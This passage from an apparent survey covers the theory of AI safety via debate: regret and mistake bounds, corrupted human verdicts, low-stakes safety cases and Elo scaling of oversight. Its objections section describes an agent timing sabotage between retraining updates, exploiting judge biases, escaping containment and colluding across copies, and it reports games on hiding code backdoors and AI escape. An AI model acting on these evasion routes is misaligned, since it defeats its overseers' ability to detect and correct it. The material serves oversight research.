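where *h* ranges over the labellings that the verdicts on *q* have not ruled out. The minimum appears because the debaters choose the path, and the maximum because any remaining labelling could be the truth. The debate learning dimension *d* of a class of judges is the greatest depth of any such tree. In the library example, a tree in which every verdict is "safe" has depth 10, and no tree is deeper.

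This definition is modelled on the Littlestone dimension, which *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes and extends. It applies to ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after every prediction. Each node of a Littlestone tree holds a question and has two branches, one for each label, and every path must agree with some labelling in the class. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree of this kind. The true label can always be the opposite of the learner's prediction, so in the worst case the learner makes one mistake at each level. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that this dimension equals the best mistake bound a learner can guarantee without randomness.

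The library question has only two possible labellings and a Littlestone dimension of 1, but a debate dimension of 10. Even with 41 possible labellings, an ordinary learner that predicts the label given by most of the remaining labellings makes at most five mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. In the library example, a "safe" verdict rules out only two of the 41 judges.

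The debate version also has to keep track of past mistakes. Suppose Alice has answered "safe" in the first ten debates and every verdict has been "safe". She has made no mistakes if the code is safe and ten if it is not. She should now answer "unsafe" until the search ends, so that she makes at most ten mistakes in total. If she ignored the past and alternated over the remaining ten debates, the total could reach 15. An ordinary learner can ignore past mistakes because every labelling still possible agrees with all the labels revealed so far, and so implies the same number of mistakes.

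The earlier paper *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) shows that the missing labels cause this difference. In its setting, a learner might call an animal a zebra because it resembles a zebra in an earlier picture, and the teacher might reply that it is a horse because it has no stripes. The tree for this problem also has the learner's moves on its branches, since the teacher's explanation depends on which picture the learner chose. But the learner finds out about every mistake, so there is no need to keep a separate count for each hypothesis. In one class of problems, the learner needs to make only one mistake with these explanations, although the Littlestone dimension without them is infinite.

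Lechner and colleagues prove that the debate dimension, *d*, equals the best mistake bound for two debaters who cooperate and don't randomise. If the verdicts follow the deepest tree, some labelling that is still possible implies at least *d* mistakes, whatever the debaters do. The debaters can keep the total to at most *d* by using a version of Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. In each round, they choose the label and arguments that minimise the worst possible total of past and future mistakes. This worst total starts at no more than *d* and never rises.

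Debaters who sample their arguments, as language models usually do, can learn even when the debate dimension is infinite. In another example from the same paper, each debater has two possible arguments, so each question has four possible exchanges. Three lead to the right verdict and one to the wrong verdict, and which one misleads the judge varies unpredictably between questions. All the questions have the same true label. If the debaters follow a fixed plan and every question is new, each verdict could be wrong, so they can never rule out either label and the debate dimension is infinite. If they choose their arguments at random, each verdict is right with probability 3/4. Alice can then label every question with the majority of past verdicts, and her expected number of mistakes stays below nine however long the debates continue.

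### Regret limits the number of mistakes

So far the debaters have shared the goal of labelling questions correctly. In ordinary debate, Alice wins when the verdict agrees with her label and Bob wins when it doesn't. Lechner and colleagues ask what each debater should minimise in that case.

Let *M* be the number of wrong labels in *T* rounds, and let *L*(Alice) and *L*(Bob) be the number of rounds each debater loses. A round is irrefutable if Alice gives the true label and supports it with arguments that win no matter what Bob replies. Let *U* be the number of irrefutable rounds.

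Regret here compares a debater with one who knows the judge, instead of with the best fixed argument in hindsight. If Alice had known the judge, she could have won every round, so her regret *R*(Alice) equals *L*(Alice). Bob would have lost the irrefutable rounds anyway, so his regret *R*(Bob) is *L*(Bob) − *U*. Exactly one debater loses each round, so *T* = *L*(Alice) + *L*(Bob). Alice's label is right in every irrefutable round, so mistakes can only occur in the other *T* − *U* rounds:

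*M* ≤ *T* − *U* = *L*(Alice) + *L*(Bob) − *U* = *R*(Alice) + *R*(Bob).

For example, suppose Alice loses 12 of 100 debates and Bob loses 88, of which 80 are irrefutable. Alice's regret is 12 and Bob's is 8, so Alice has given at most 20 wrong labels.

### A critic who always agrees

Minimising worst-case losses without allowing for irrefutable rounds gives no such guarantee. Suppose the same question comes up in every round and Alice has two arguments, one sound and one weak. The table shows the judge's verdict.

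| | Bob argues for 0 | Bob argues for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses the sound argument | True label | True label |
| Alice uses the weak argument | 0 | 1 |

Neither debater knows the true label or which argument is sound, so there are four possible judges. Alice picks one of the four combinations of label and argument at random, keeps it while she wins, and switches to an untried one when she loses.

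Alice might use the sound argument with the true label every time, so Bob could lose all *T* rounds whatever he does. Every strategy has the same worst-case loss, so all count as optimal, including always arguing for the label Alice has just given. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong label and the weak argument. If Bob agrees with her, the judge does too, and she repeats the mistake in every later round. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least *T*/4, and it rises to about *T*/3 because she can also reach this combination on her second try. She loses at most one round, so her record looks excellent despite these mistakes.

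If Bob minimises regret, he argues against Alice's label every time. Alice then loses with every combination of label and argument except the true label with the sound argument, and Bob's regret is zero. On average she tries 1.5 of the three losing combinations before she finds the winning one, so she makes at most 1.5 mistakes in expectation. The expected number is exactly one, because one of the losing combinations contains the true label and so doesn't count as a mistake.

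Reinforcement learning would probably not produce the agreeable Bob, because Bob would win more often against weak arguments by contradicting Alice. But he can learn this only if he tries contradicting her. The debate safety case of Buhl and colleagues requires guarantees about exploration, and this example shows why they matter even with only two arguments.

### When cooperation does better

Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which minimising worst-case regret isn't enough. Suppose every routine code change is safe, and for each change one of two test logs proves it, but Alice can't tell which. The judge rules "safe" if Alice cites the right log or Bob argues for "safe", and "unsafe" otherwise. One special change also comes up repeatedly, and the judge rules correctly on it whatever the debaters argue.

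Cooperating debaters can label every routine change "safe". They make at most one mistake on the special change, because the first verdict reveals its label. The debate dimension of this class is 1.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob are opponents. When every change is routine and new, and Bob always argues for "unsafe", Alice can't expect to win more than half the rounds, so her worst-case regret is at least *T*/2 with any strategy. If she guesses the special change's label at random each time it appears, her worst-case regret is still *T*/2, so the strategy counts as optimal. But if all 1,000 rounds concern the special change, she makes 500 mistakes on average.

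The paper's introduction describes this as a case where "learning is impossible when the debaters act adversarially", but the proof shows only that the worst-case regret criterion allows Alice to fail. She could instead remember the first verdict on the special change and repeat it. Her worst-case regret would be the same, and she would make at most one mistake, even with Bob as her opponent. A proposer trained on verdicts would be rewarded for remembering, since random guesses lose half the rounds on the special change. The example is better evidence against judging debaters only by their worst case than against making them opponents.

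### When some verdicts are wrong

The results so far assume that every verdict follows the judge's true standard. Lechner and colleagues also allow up to *k* verdicts to be corrupted, for example because a reviewer was tired or misread an argument. They prove that for every *d* there is a class of judges with debate dimension *d* for which even cooperating debaters make on the order of *k* × *d* mistakes.

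The proof uses the library example. Suppose up to five verdicts may be corrupted. The reviewer could then miss the listed library the first five times a debater names it, so the debaters have to name each library six times to be sure that none is on the list, which takes 120 debates instead of 20. By the earlier argument, a pair with a fixed plan can make 60 mistakes before it knows the answer, compared with ten when every verdict is reliable.

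An ordinary online learner is much less sensitive to errors. Filmus and colleagues prove that, with Littlestone dimension *L* and *k* wrong labels, the best randomized learner makes *k* plus order √(*kL*) + *L* mistakes in expectation. The best deterministic learner makes about 2*k* mistakes when *k* is large. These figures count mistakes against the labels the learner sees, and counting against the true labels adds at most *k*.

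The difference matters over long training runs. Suppose 1 percent of the verdicts in 10,000 debates are corrupted, so *k* is 100, and both dimensions are 10. Ignoring constants, the ordinary learner makes about 140 mistakes, an error rate of about 1.4 percent, close to the 1 percent of labels that are wrong. The debaters may make around 1,000, or 10 percent, and that rate doesn't fall with more debates if the share of corrupted verdicts stays the same.

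Lechner and colleagues match the lower bound with a randomised method that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes in expectation:

1. Run 4*k* copies of the Standard Optimal Algorithm.
2. Label each question with the majority vote of the copies.
3. Pick one copy at random, use its arguments in the debate, and show the verdict to that copy alone.

Each corrupted verdict reaches only one copy, so at least 3*k* copies never receive one. A copy that receives only reliable verdicts gives at most *d* wrong labels in the rounds where it is picked, so such copies give at most 4*kd* wrong labels in total. When the majority is wrong, at least 2*k* copies are wrong, and at least *k* of these have received only reliable verdicts. The method therefore picks a wrong but uncorrupted copy in at least a quarter of these rounds on average, so the majority is wrong at most 16*kd* times on average.

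In the example with 10,000 debates, 16*kd* is 16,000, which exceeds the number of debates, so the guarantee is useless. With *d* = 10, the guarantee ensures an error rate below 10 percent only if fewer than one verdict in 1,600 is corrupted. The debaters also need to know an upper limit on *k* in advance so that they can choose the number of copies.

Corrupted verdicts can make learning impossible. In the example with one misleading exchange out of four, random arguments give the right verdict 75 percent of the time. If a third of the verdicts are corrupted so that they are always wrong, the share of right verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The verdicts then carry no information about the label, and Alice is wrong half the time.

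Other kinds of learning share this weakness. Bar Oz and colleagues found that when the teacher who explains mistakes sometimes errs, no general method brings the learner's error rate down to the teacher's, although this is possible for some classes. Real judges may likewise be easier to learn from than the judges in the lower bound, whose errors always hide the one informative verdict.

### How reliable are human judges?

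In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, so more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong. Not all of these verdicts count as corrupted in the model, because the debaters may have missed an argument that would have convinced the judge, but the error rate is still far above one in 1,600. Combining several people's verdicts with a weighted vote gave an accuracy of 65.3 percent.

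Some human errors are systematic. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used more words, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to have a lasting influence. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The study used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect without this selection may be smaller.

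The model can treat a consistent bias as part of the judge's standard, as long as Alice still has arguments for the true label that no reply can defeat. The debaters can then learn which arguments to avoid, but only if the class of possible judges includes one with that bias. Nobody has written down such a class for human judges.

### A bound on mistakes, not on computation

The Standard Optimal Algorithm considers every possible move against every judge that could still be the true one, and there are too many 1,000-bit arguments to list. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) notes that even Littlestone's original algorithm isn't necessarily fast. Learning from a class of judges with a small dimension may therefore take little data but more computation than any real system can perform.

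The dimension also doesn't limit how long learning takes. The debaters may make their last mistake after a million rounds, and because they never see the true labels, they may not know whether they have finished.

Two features of the model could make learning look harder or easier than it is in practice. The binary verdict could make it look harder, because it contains at most one bit, whereas a score could reveal that an argument was nearly good enough. Kenton and colleagues use a more informative reward, the share of eight votes. Lechner and colleagues keep the judge's standard fixed, which could make learning look easier. *Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers* studies the opposite problem, in which the judge learns, and points out that a verifier and the model it checks can each change what the other sees during training.

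### Debaters with aims of their own

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters is promising and underexplored. In their theorems, cooperating debaters share the aim of minimising wrong labels. A developer can't reward this aim directly, because the labels are unknown. If the developer instead rewards both debaters when the judge agrees with Alice, we should expect Bob to support whatever she says. In the example with the sound and weak arguments, that behaviour leaves Alice repeating a wrong label forever. The advantage of cooperation therefore depends on debaters who already want the right answer, which is what debate training is supposed to produce.

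Cooperation has done well in tests with models that have no evident reason to deceive. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 620 difficult questions on which two AI consultants disagreed and one consultant was right. The consultants either debated, each defending its first answer, or cooperated, looking for the source of their disagreement and changing their answers if they wished. Weak AI judges were right 49.2 percent of the time after the debates and 62.1 percent after the cooperative discussions.

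The judges contributed little to the second figure. The consultants almost always reached agreement, and one judge, when checked, accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. If the consultants agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge was therefore unlikely to correct it. On average, the more accurate consultant's first answers were right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the judges' answers after the discussion. Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges with one pair of consultants, and these judges did better with debate. The researchers assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest.

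A critic can also be free to agree with the proposer without having to seek consensus. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic decide whether to support the proposer's solution to problems in code, logic and mathematics. This helped the judge reject wrong solutions when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge could check the critic's points. However, the judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" its opinion. One commenter objected that the setup was a "scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case.

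Elasky and colleagues plan to train such debaters with a reward that penalises both if they agree on a wrong answer. This would discourage collusion, but it requires someone to know the right answer, and nobody does in the setting of Lechner and colleagues. When the answers are unknown, opposing debaters have a practical advantage, because a reward based on the verdict alone gives Bob a reason to expose Alice's errors. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, an opposing critic prevented most of the deception that Alice learned when she trained alone. The experiments on cooperation involved no training, so they don't show whether two debaters would remain truthful if agreeing became the easiest way to earn a reward.

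## From regret bounds to bounded harm

A bound on the number of mistakes doesn't limit the harm they do, because one mistake may be far more harmful than another. In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed working first on "low-stakes" alignment, the case in which no small set of decisions can do serious harm. The developer can then keep training the system on new data while people use it, and a regret bound limits the total harm from its mistakes. Buhl and colleagues use this idea in the last part of their safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

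### The low-stakes argument

Suppose an AI system makes *T* decisions in a row. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected value of the outcome if the system makes decision *y* at time *t* and then behaves as an aligned system would. The most a single decision can change *U*ₜ is ρ, which is unrelated to the ρ that measures stability or sensitivity in debate protocols. The update delay *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from any one of them. A setting is low-stakes if ρ*k*, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

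The argument has four steps:

1. The total loss is the sum of the losses from single decisions. *U*ₜ already assumes aligned behaviour later, so the value expected after decision *t* equals the value of making an aligned decision at *t* + 1. If *y*\*ₜ is the aligned decision, the gap between an aligned system and the real one is therefore Σ [*U*ₜ(*y*\*ₜ) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ)].
2. The developer can score each decision with an estimate of *U*ₜ that is right on average.
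3. Training on these scores keeps the total regret within the order of ρ*k*√*T*.
4. The losses in step 1 are the system's regret compared with an aligned system, so they have the same bound.

Guarantees in machine learning often fail under distribution shift, when a system encounters situations unlike those it trained on. An online regret bound still holds under such a shift because it applies to any sequence of situations. The system may perform badly for a while after a change, but the bound already includes those losses.

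For example, suppose an agent makes a million decisions, each of which can cost a company at most $1,000, with an update delay of 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is $100 million, out of a possible $1 billion. After 100 million decisions, the bound is $1 billion, out of a possible $100 billion. The bound on the average loss per decision has fallen from $100 to $10, but the bound on the total keeps growing.

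### From convex losses to neural networks

Step 3 has a proof if the loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward like a bowl. Let *w*ₜ be the system's weights, *g*ₜ the gradient of the loss at those weights, and *w*\* the best fixed weights. Gradient descent moves the weights by −η*g*ₜ, where η is the step size. This changes the squared distance to *w*\* by

−2η*g*ₜ · (*w*ₜ − *w*\*) + η²|*g*ₜ|².

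The loss is convex, so the excess loss in that round is at most *g*ₜ · (*w*ₜ − *w*\*). A round with a large excess loss therefore moves the weights noticeably closer to *w*\*, and the distance can't fall below zero. If the initial distance is at most *D* and no gradient is longer than *G*, the total excess loss is at most *D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2. Setting η to *D*/(*G*√*T*) makes this bound *DG*√*T*.

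For convex losses, the factor *k* in the bound is larger than necessary. A developer could rotate among *k* learners, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each handles *T*/*k* decisions, and their combined regret is on the order of *k* × ρ√(*T*/*k*) = ρ√(*kT*). In the example, that reduces the bound from $100 million to $10 million.

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so its gradient can point away from the best weights, and then the proof fails. Christiano offered a heuristic argument instead. If gradient descent can't find the best network, that limits aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also explain why an aligned network isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. The argument depends heavily on aligned networks not being much harder to find, and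 the failure of small models to learn prover-estimator debate is a reason not to assume this.

### The bound and threshold in the safety case

Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. It works for, say, 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Every action is subject to debate, and the model retrains every *k* steps on the same reward as before deployment. The table defines the quantities in their argument and gives example values.

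| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Largest loss from one decision | $1,000 |
| *k* | Update delay, in decisions | 100 |
| *T* | Total number of decisions | 1 million |
| ε′ | Error rate at the equilibrium that training reaches | 0.5% |
| ε | Higher error rate that online training must stay below | 1% |
| *n* | Actions in one run of the datacentre | 1,000 |
| *Z* | Fewest bad actions that can cause an unacceptable outcome | 25 |

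The regret bound is O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*). The second term accounts for errors that remain at equilibrium, which further training doesn't remove. In the example it is $5 million, compared with $100 million for the first term. But it grows in proportion to *T*, while the first term grows with √*T*, and the two are equal at 400 million decisions. The bound on the average loss never falls below $5 per decision.

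The main argument uses a threshold instead of a sum. Nobody knows where the judge's verdicts fail, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They argue that sabotaging the research takes at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run.

With an error rate of 1 percent, a run of 1,000 actions contains ten bad ones on average. The chance that it contains 25 or more depends heavily on how the errors occur.

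| Pattern of errors | Chance of at least 25 in a run |
|---|---|
| Each action is wrong independently | 1 in 24,000 |
| One research topic in ten confuses the agent, which then gets 10% of actions wrong | 1 in 10 |
| The agent makes exactly 25 errors in some runs and none in the others | 2 in 5 |

The last row is the worst case, because runs with 25 errors can't make up more than 10/25 of all runs if the average is ten. To keep the chance below one in 1,000 whatever the pattern, the error rate would have to be below one in 40,000.

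Uncertainty about the error rate also matters, because a single estimate can understate the risk. If the true rate is 2 percent, independent errors reach the threshold in about 15 percent of runs. A developer who sees a 10 percent chance that the rate is that high should expect at least 1.5 percent of runs to reach the threshold. Buhl and colleagues ask for a calculation that uses probability distributions for quantities such as the error rate and *Z*.

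### Feedback on short pieces

Step 2 of the low-stakes argument requires a score for every decision, but people may be able to judge only short pieces of work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent delegates parts of a task to sub-agents, could help. Yan and Lipton (2024) analyse this idea in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*.

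Suppose a 4,000-line code change consists of 40 functions of 100 lines each. A reviewer can judge a list of 40 planned functions or the lines of one function, but not the whole change. In Yan and Lipton's model, a high-level policy chooses which functions to write, and low-level policies write them. The reviewer scores each line from 0 to 1. A low-level policy also gets a bonus if it finishes in the state the plan called for. In this example, the bonus is at least 8,000, twice the highest score the whole change could earn. Without the bonus, a policy might write lines that score well but don't provide what the next function needs.

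The reviewer never has to score the plan. Over *K* attempts, the total regret is at most a sum over the different sub-tasks, so errors in the sub-tasks add up rather than multiply. Each sub-task contributes the regret from learning it plus a term that grows with the square root of how often it came up. With a standard learning algorithm, the total grows like √*K*, up to logarithmic factors.

The result is weaker if the reviewer can only say which of two pieces is better. Comparing versions of the same function never shows whether a good permissions function is worth more than a good logging function. Yan and Lipton prove that some regret can remain no matter how many of these comparisons the reviewer makes, so the reviewer may also have to compare plans.

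The reviewer could judge each plan by how well the current low-level policies would carry it out. With *N*ₗ comparisons of pieces and *N*ₕ comparisons of plans, the error is then on the order of *N*ₗ^(−1/2) + *N*ₕ^(−1/2). The reviewer could more easily judge each plan as if every function will be perfect, but the first term then becomes *N*ₗ^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reducing that term to 1 percent would take 100 million comparisons of pieces instead of 10,000.

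These bounds assume that someone already knows a good way to divide the task and that the low-level policies can reach every goal. They also help only if similar sub-tasks recur, because each new kind of sub-task adds its own regret. More basically, the model limits the length of the piece a reviewer scores but not how much the reviewer must know to score it, since whether 100 lines are safe can depend on the other 3,900.

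### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the low-stakes assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

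Low average regret is not enough to bound harm. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds is wrong only 1 percent of the time. But if each mistake carries an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding one.

The agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation, and it gets no other feedback. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Total regret has to approach zero as the number of rounds *T* grows, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should too.

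The agent can learn from earlier answers only if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by *n* numbers. They assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, its chance of safety in that round changes by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations.

Even this isn't enough in general. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. With *L* = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, although the mentor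 would always avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret approaches 1 for any agent that asks questions in a share of rounds approaching zero.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension *d*, or with finite VC dimension *d* if the situations are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible assignment of two actions. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and updates it with the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. It also asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and these additional requests for help limit the risk from each one.

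The bounds for two possible actions are

regret: O((*dL*/σ) × *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × log *T*)

questions: O(*T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) × ((*d*/σ) log *T* + *R*ⁿ)).

Here *R* is the greatest distance between any two situations. In the VC case, no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The Littlestone case does not depend on σ, which can be set to 1.

The share of questions falls very slowly when *n* is large. If we ignore the other factors, it falls to 10 percent after a million rounds when *n* = 1, but only after 10⁴² rounds when *n* = 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves the exponent, which reduces the 10⁴² rounds to 10²².

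The later paper also covers agents that must do useful work and whose actions determine what situations they face next. An agent that has ruined everything may have no better action left, so comparing it with the mentor in its own situation would show no further regret. The paper instead compares it with a mentor who started from the same point and followed a separate path. Total regret and the number of questions both grow like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), up to other factors, so their averages over time approach zero.

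The paper acknowledges that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and relies on perfect detection of unfamiliar situations. In oversight games, the mentor is also a problem, because people who can't judge the agent's work may not know which action is safe either. The mentor needn't be optimal, so a cautious person who always refuses would qualify, but low regret would then guarantee only that the agent does about as well as it would by always refusing.

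### Objections

If a single bad action can cause a disaster, an agent with an error rate of 1 percent will almost certainly cause one within 1,000 actions. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument doesn't cover such cases and probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. They hope to extend it by having the agent generate many candidate actions and applying the debate training to these before it acts. They also think it plausible that people judge severe errors more reliably than minor ones. Neither idea has a proof yet. For now, the argument depends on containment, because an action that lets the agent escape or disable its own retraining makes ρ very large.

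**Errors timed to evade correction.** With an update delay of 100 and a threshold of 25, an agent could complete its sabotage between two updates. A delay below 25 would ensure at least one update before the sabotage was complete, but one update may not remove the behaviour. Limiting only the average error rate also allows an agent to concentrate its errors. Over 40 runs, a rate of 1 percent allows 400 bad actions, which could all occur in one run. Resetting the datacentre makes coordination between runs harder, although Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

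Retraining can also do damage. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that the weights that change during deployment also encode the model's safety training. Debate can restore honesty only where its reward detects dishonesty. Further training may also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm.

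**Slow, cumulative harm.** The threshold argument treats each run separately, but a company builds on its earlier research. At two runs a day, the example agent takes about 7,300 bad actions a year. If the effects of these actions accumulate across runs, the agent passes the threshold of 25 on the second day. Papers could also contain statements that are misleading but not false, and a debate about truth might never penalize them. Christiano recognised that a world can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. A regret bound covers this kind of harm only if each decision's score reflects its small contribution to the harm.

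The regret bound measures loss by the judge's scores in training, so an agent that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge, such as trust in official-looking certificates, has low measured regret. Further training reinforces the habit. Systematic errors like this don't average out the way the judge's random errors should.

Repeated checks have the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues would use a finished paper only if it survives every debate in a series. If a false paper has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving each debate, it passes ten of them about once in 1,000 attempts. If it exploits a bias that raises that chance to 99 percent, it passes all ten about 90 percent of the time. They propose measuring such biases with trial debates on questions with known answers, and perhaps letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. But tests on mathematics may not show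 how people judge research plans. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to secure.

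## Elo ratings and security games as models of unequal players

A safety case has to estimate how often oversight will fail for particular models, and bounds on circuits, queries or regret don't provide that estimate. Some researchers start instead from abilities they can measure. Elo ratings summarise how often one player beats another, while quantal response models describe how reliably a player picks the better option. Neither requires knowing how much computation a player uses, but the accuracy of their predictions depends on the quality of the measurements.

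### From rating gaps to win rates

Elo ratings come from chess. If an overseer has rating *G* and the system it oversees has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Every 400 Elo points by which an overseer trails multiply the odds against the overseer by ten. An overseer wins 24 percent of games when 200 points behind, about 9 percent when 400 behind, and 1 percent when 800 behind.

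In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) want oversight failure rates like those regulators set for aircraft, where the US limit is one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. By the Elo formula, an overseer needs a lead of about 2,000 points to fail only once in 100,000 games.

The overseer is called the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. Each language model gets two ratings per game, one for each role, because a model may be better at catching lies than at telling them. Ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers, serve as a measure of general ability.

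They expect a model's rating in a game to depend on its general rating *g* as follows:

- *E*₁, if *g* is at most *g*₁
- *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*₂, if *g* is at least *g*₂

A model with general ability below *g*₁ is too weak to play properly, and one above *g*₂ plays as well as possible. Between the two, each point of general ability adds α points to the model's rating in the game.

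Engels and colleagues tested this curve on a version of the game Nim. Two players count upwards, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending successive turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs played each other. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, then rose, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy. The test is favourable because the game has a perfect strategy that fits in a few lines of code, and nobody knows at what ability debate would level off.

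### Mafia and debate

In the Mafia game, one Guard model plays five villagers and a Houdini model plays a secret killer among them. The killer eliminates a villager each night, and each day everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The killer wins when only one villager remains. Elo ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability. The villagers' ratings rose faster, so greater ability helped detection more than deception.

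In debate, the Guard is the judge and a single Houdini model plays both debaters, who argue for three rounds. The judge can't see the source text. On questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while the strength of the debaters made no difference. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither role improved much.

Engels and colleagues consider this promising, because a good judge may withstand very persuasive debaters. But a stronger Houdini also argues better for the truth, which may offset its greater skill at arguing for falsehoods. The experiment doesn't test a dishonest debater against a weaker honest one, the case that worried Irving in prover-estimator debate.

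When the Houdini is 400 Arena points ahead, the model predicts that oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in a game about hiding backdoors in code, and 9.4 percent in a simulated escape from an AI company.

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other games, but this can't be right for Mafia if the villagers draw lots to decide whom to eliminate. When the first vote comes before the first night, they have a 1/6 chance of catching the killer at that vote and, if they miss, a 1/4 chance at the next. Their overall chance is 37.5 percent, and it is higher when the night comes first. A success rate of 13.5 percent would mean that discussion leaves the villagers much worse off than drawing lots. Under the Elo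 formula, a Guard's chances can shrink towards zero even when a simple rule guarantees a higher success rate.

In the backdoor game, Houdini ratings rose faster than Guard ratings because stronger models produced working backdoors more often. The Guards were no worse at spotting working backdoors written by stronger models.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

Nested oversight could let a weak overseer avoid facing a much stronger system directly. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does.

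Suppose game ratings rise one for one with general ability in both roles. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of equal steps, and *a* the Guard's lead in game rating over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chain then succeeds with probability

*p*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *a*)/400)]^(−*n*).

The table applies this formula to a total gap of 800 points.

| Steps | No lead | Lead of 400 | Lead of 800 |
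|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |
| 20 | Below 0.001% | 9% | 78% |

Smaller steps make each game easier but give the chain more chances to fail. With a lead of 400, a Guard still loses 9 percent of games against an equally able Houdini, so beyond a certain point extra steps lower the success rate. With no lead, a single step is best. For very large leads, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln 10/400, or about 4.6 here. Changing the game to increase the Guard's lead can help more than changing the number of steps. Going from one step to four raises the success rate from 9 to 33 percent, and doubling the lead then raises it to 88 percent.

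The Guard's lead over the Houdini can also change along the chain. In debate and Mafia, the Guard's rating rises faster than the Houdini's, so the best number of steps grows with the gap. In the backdoor game, the lead shrinks, and the best number of steps is two for moderate gaps and one for large gaps.

A developer who repeats the process for every new generation of models also accumulates risk. If each round fails 1 percent of the time, the chance that no round has failed drops to one half after 69 rounds. At the failure rate predicted for debate, that chance drops to one half after about one round.

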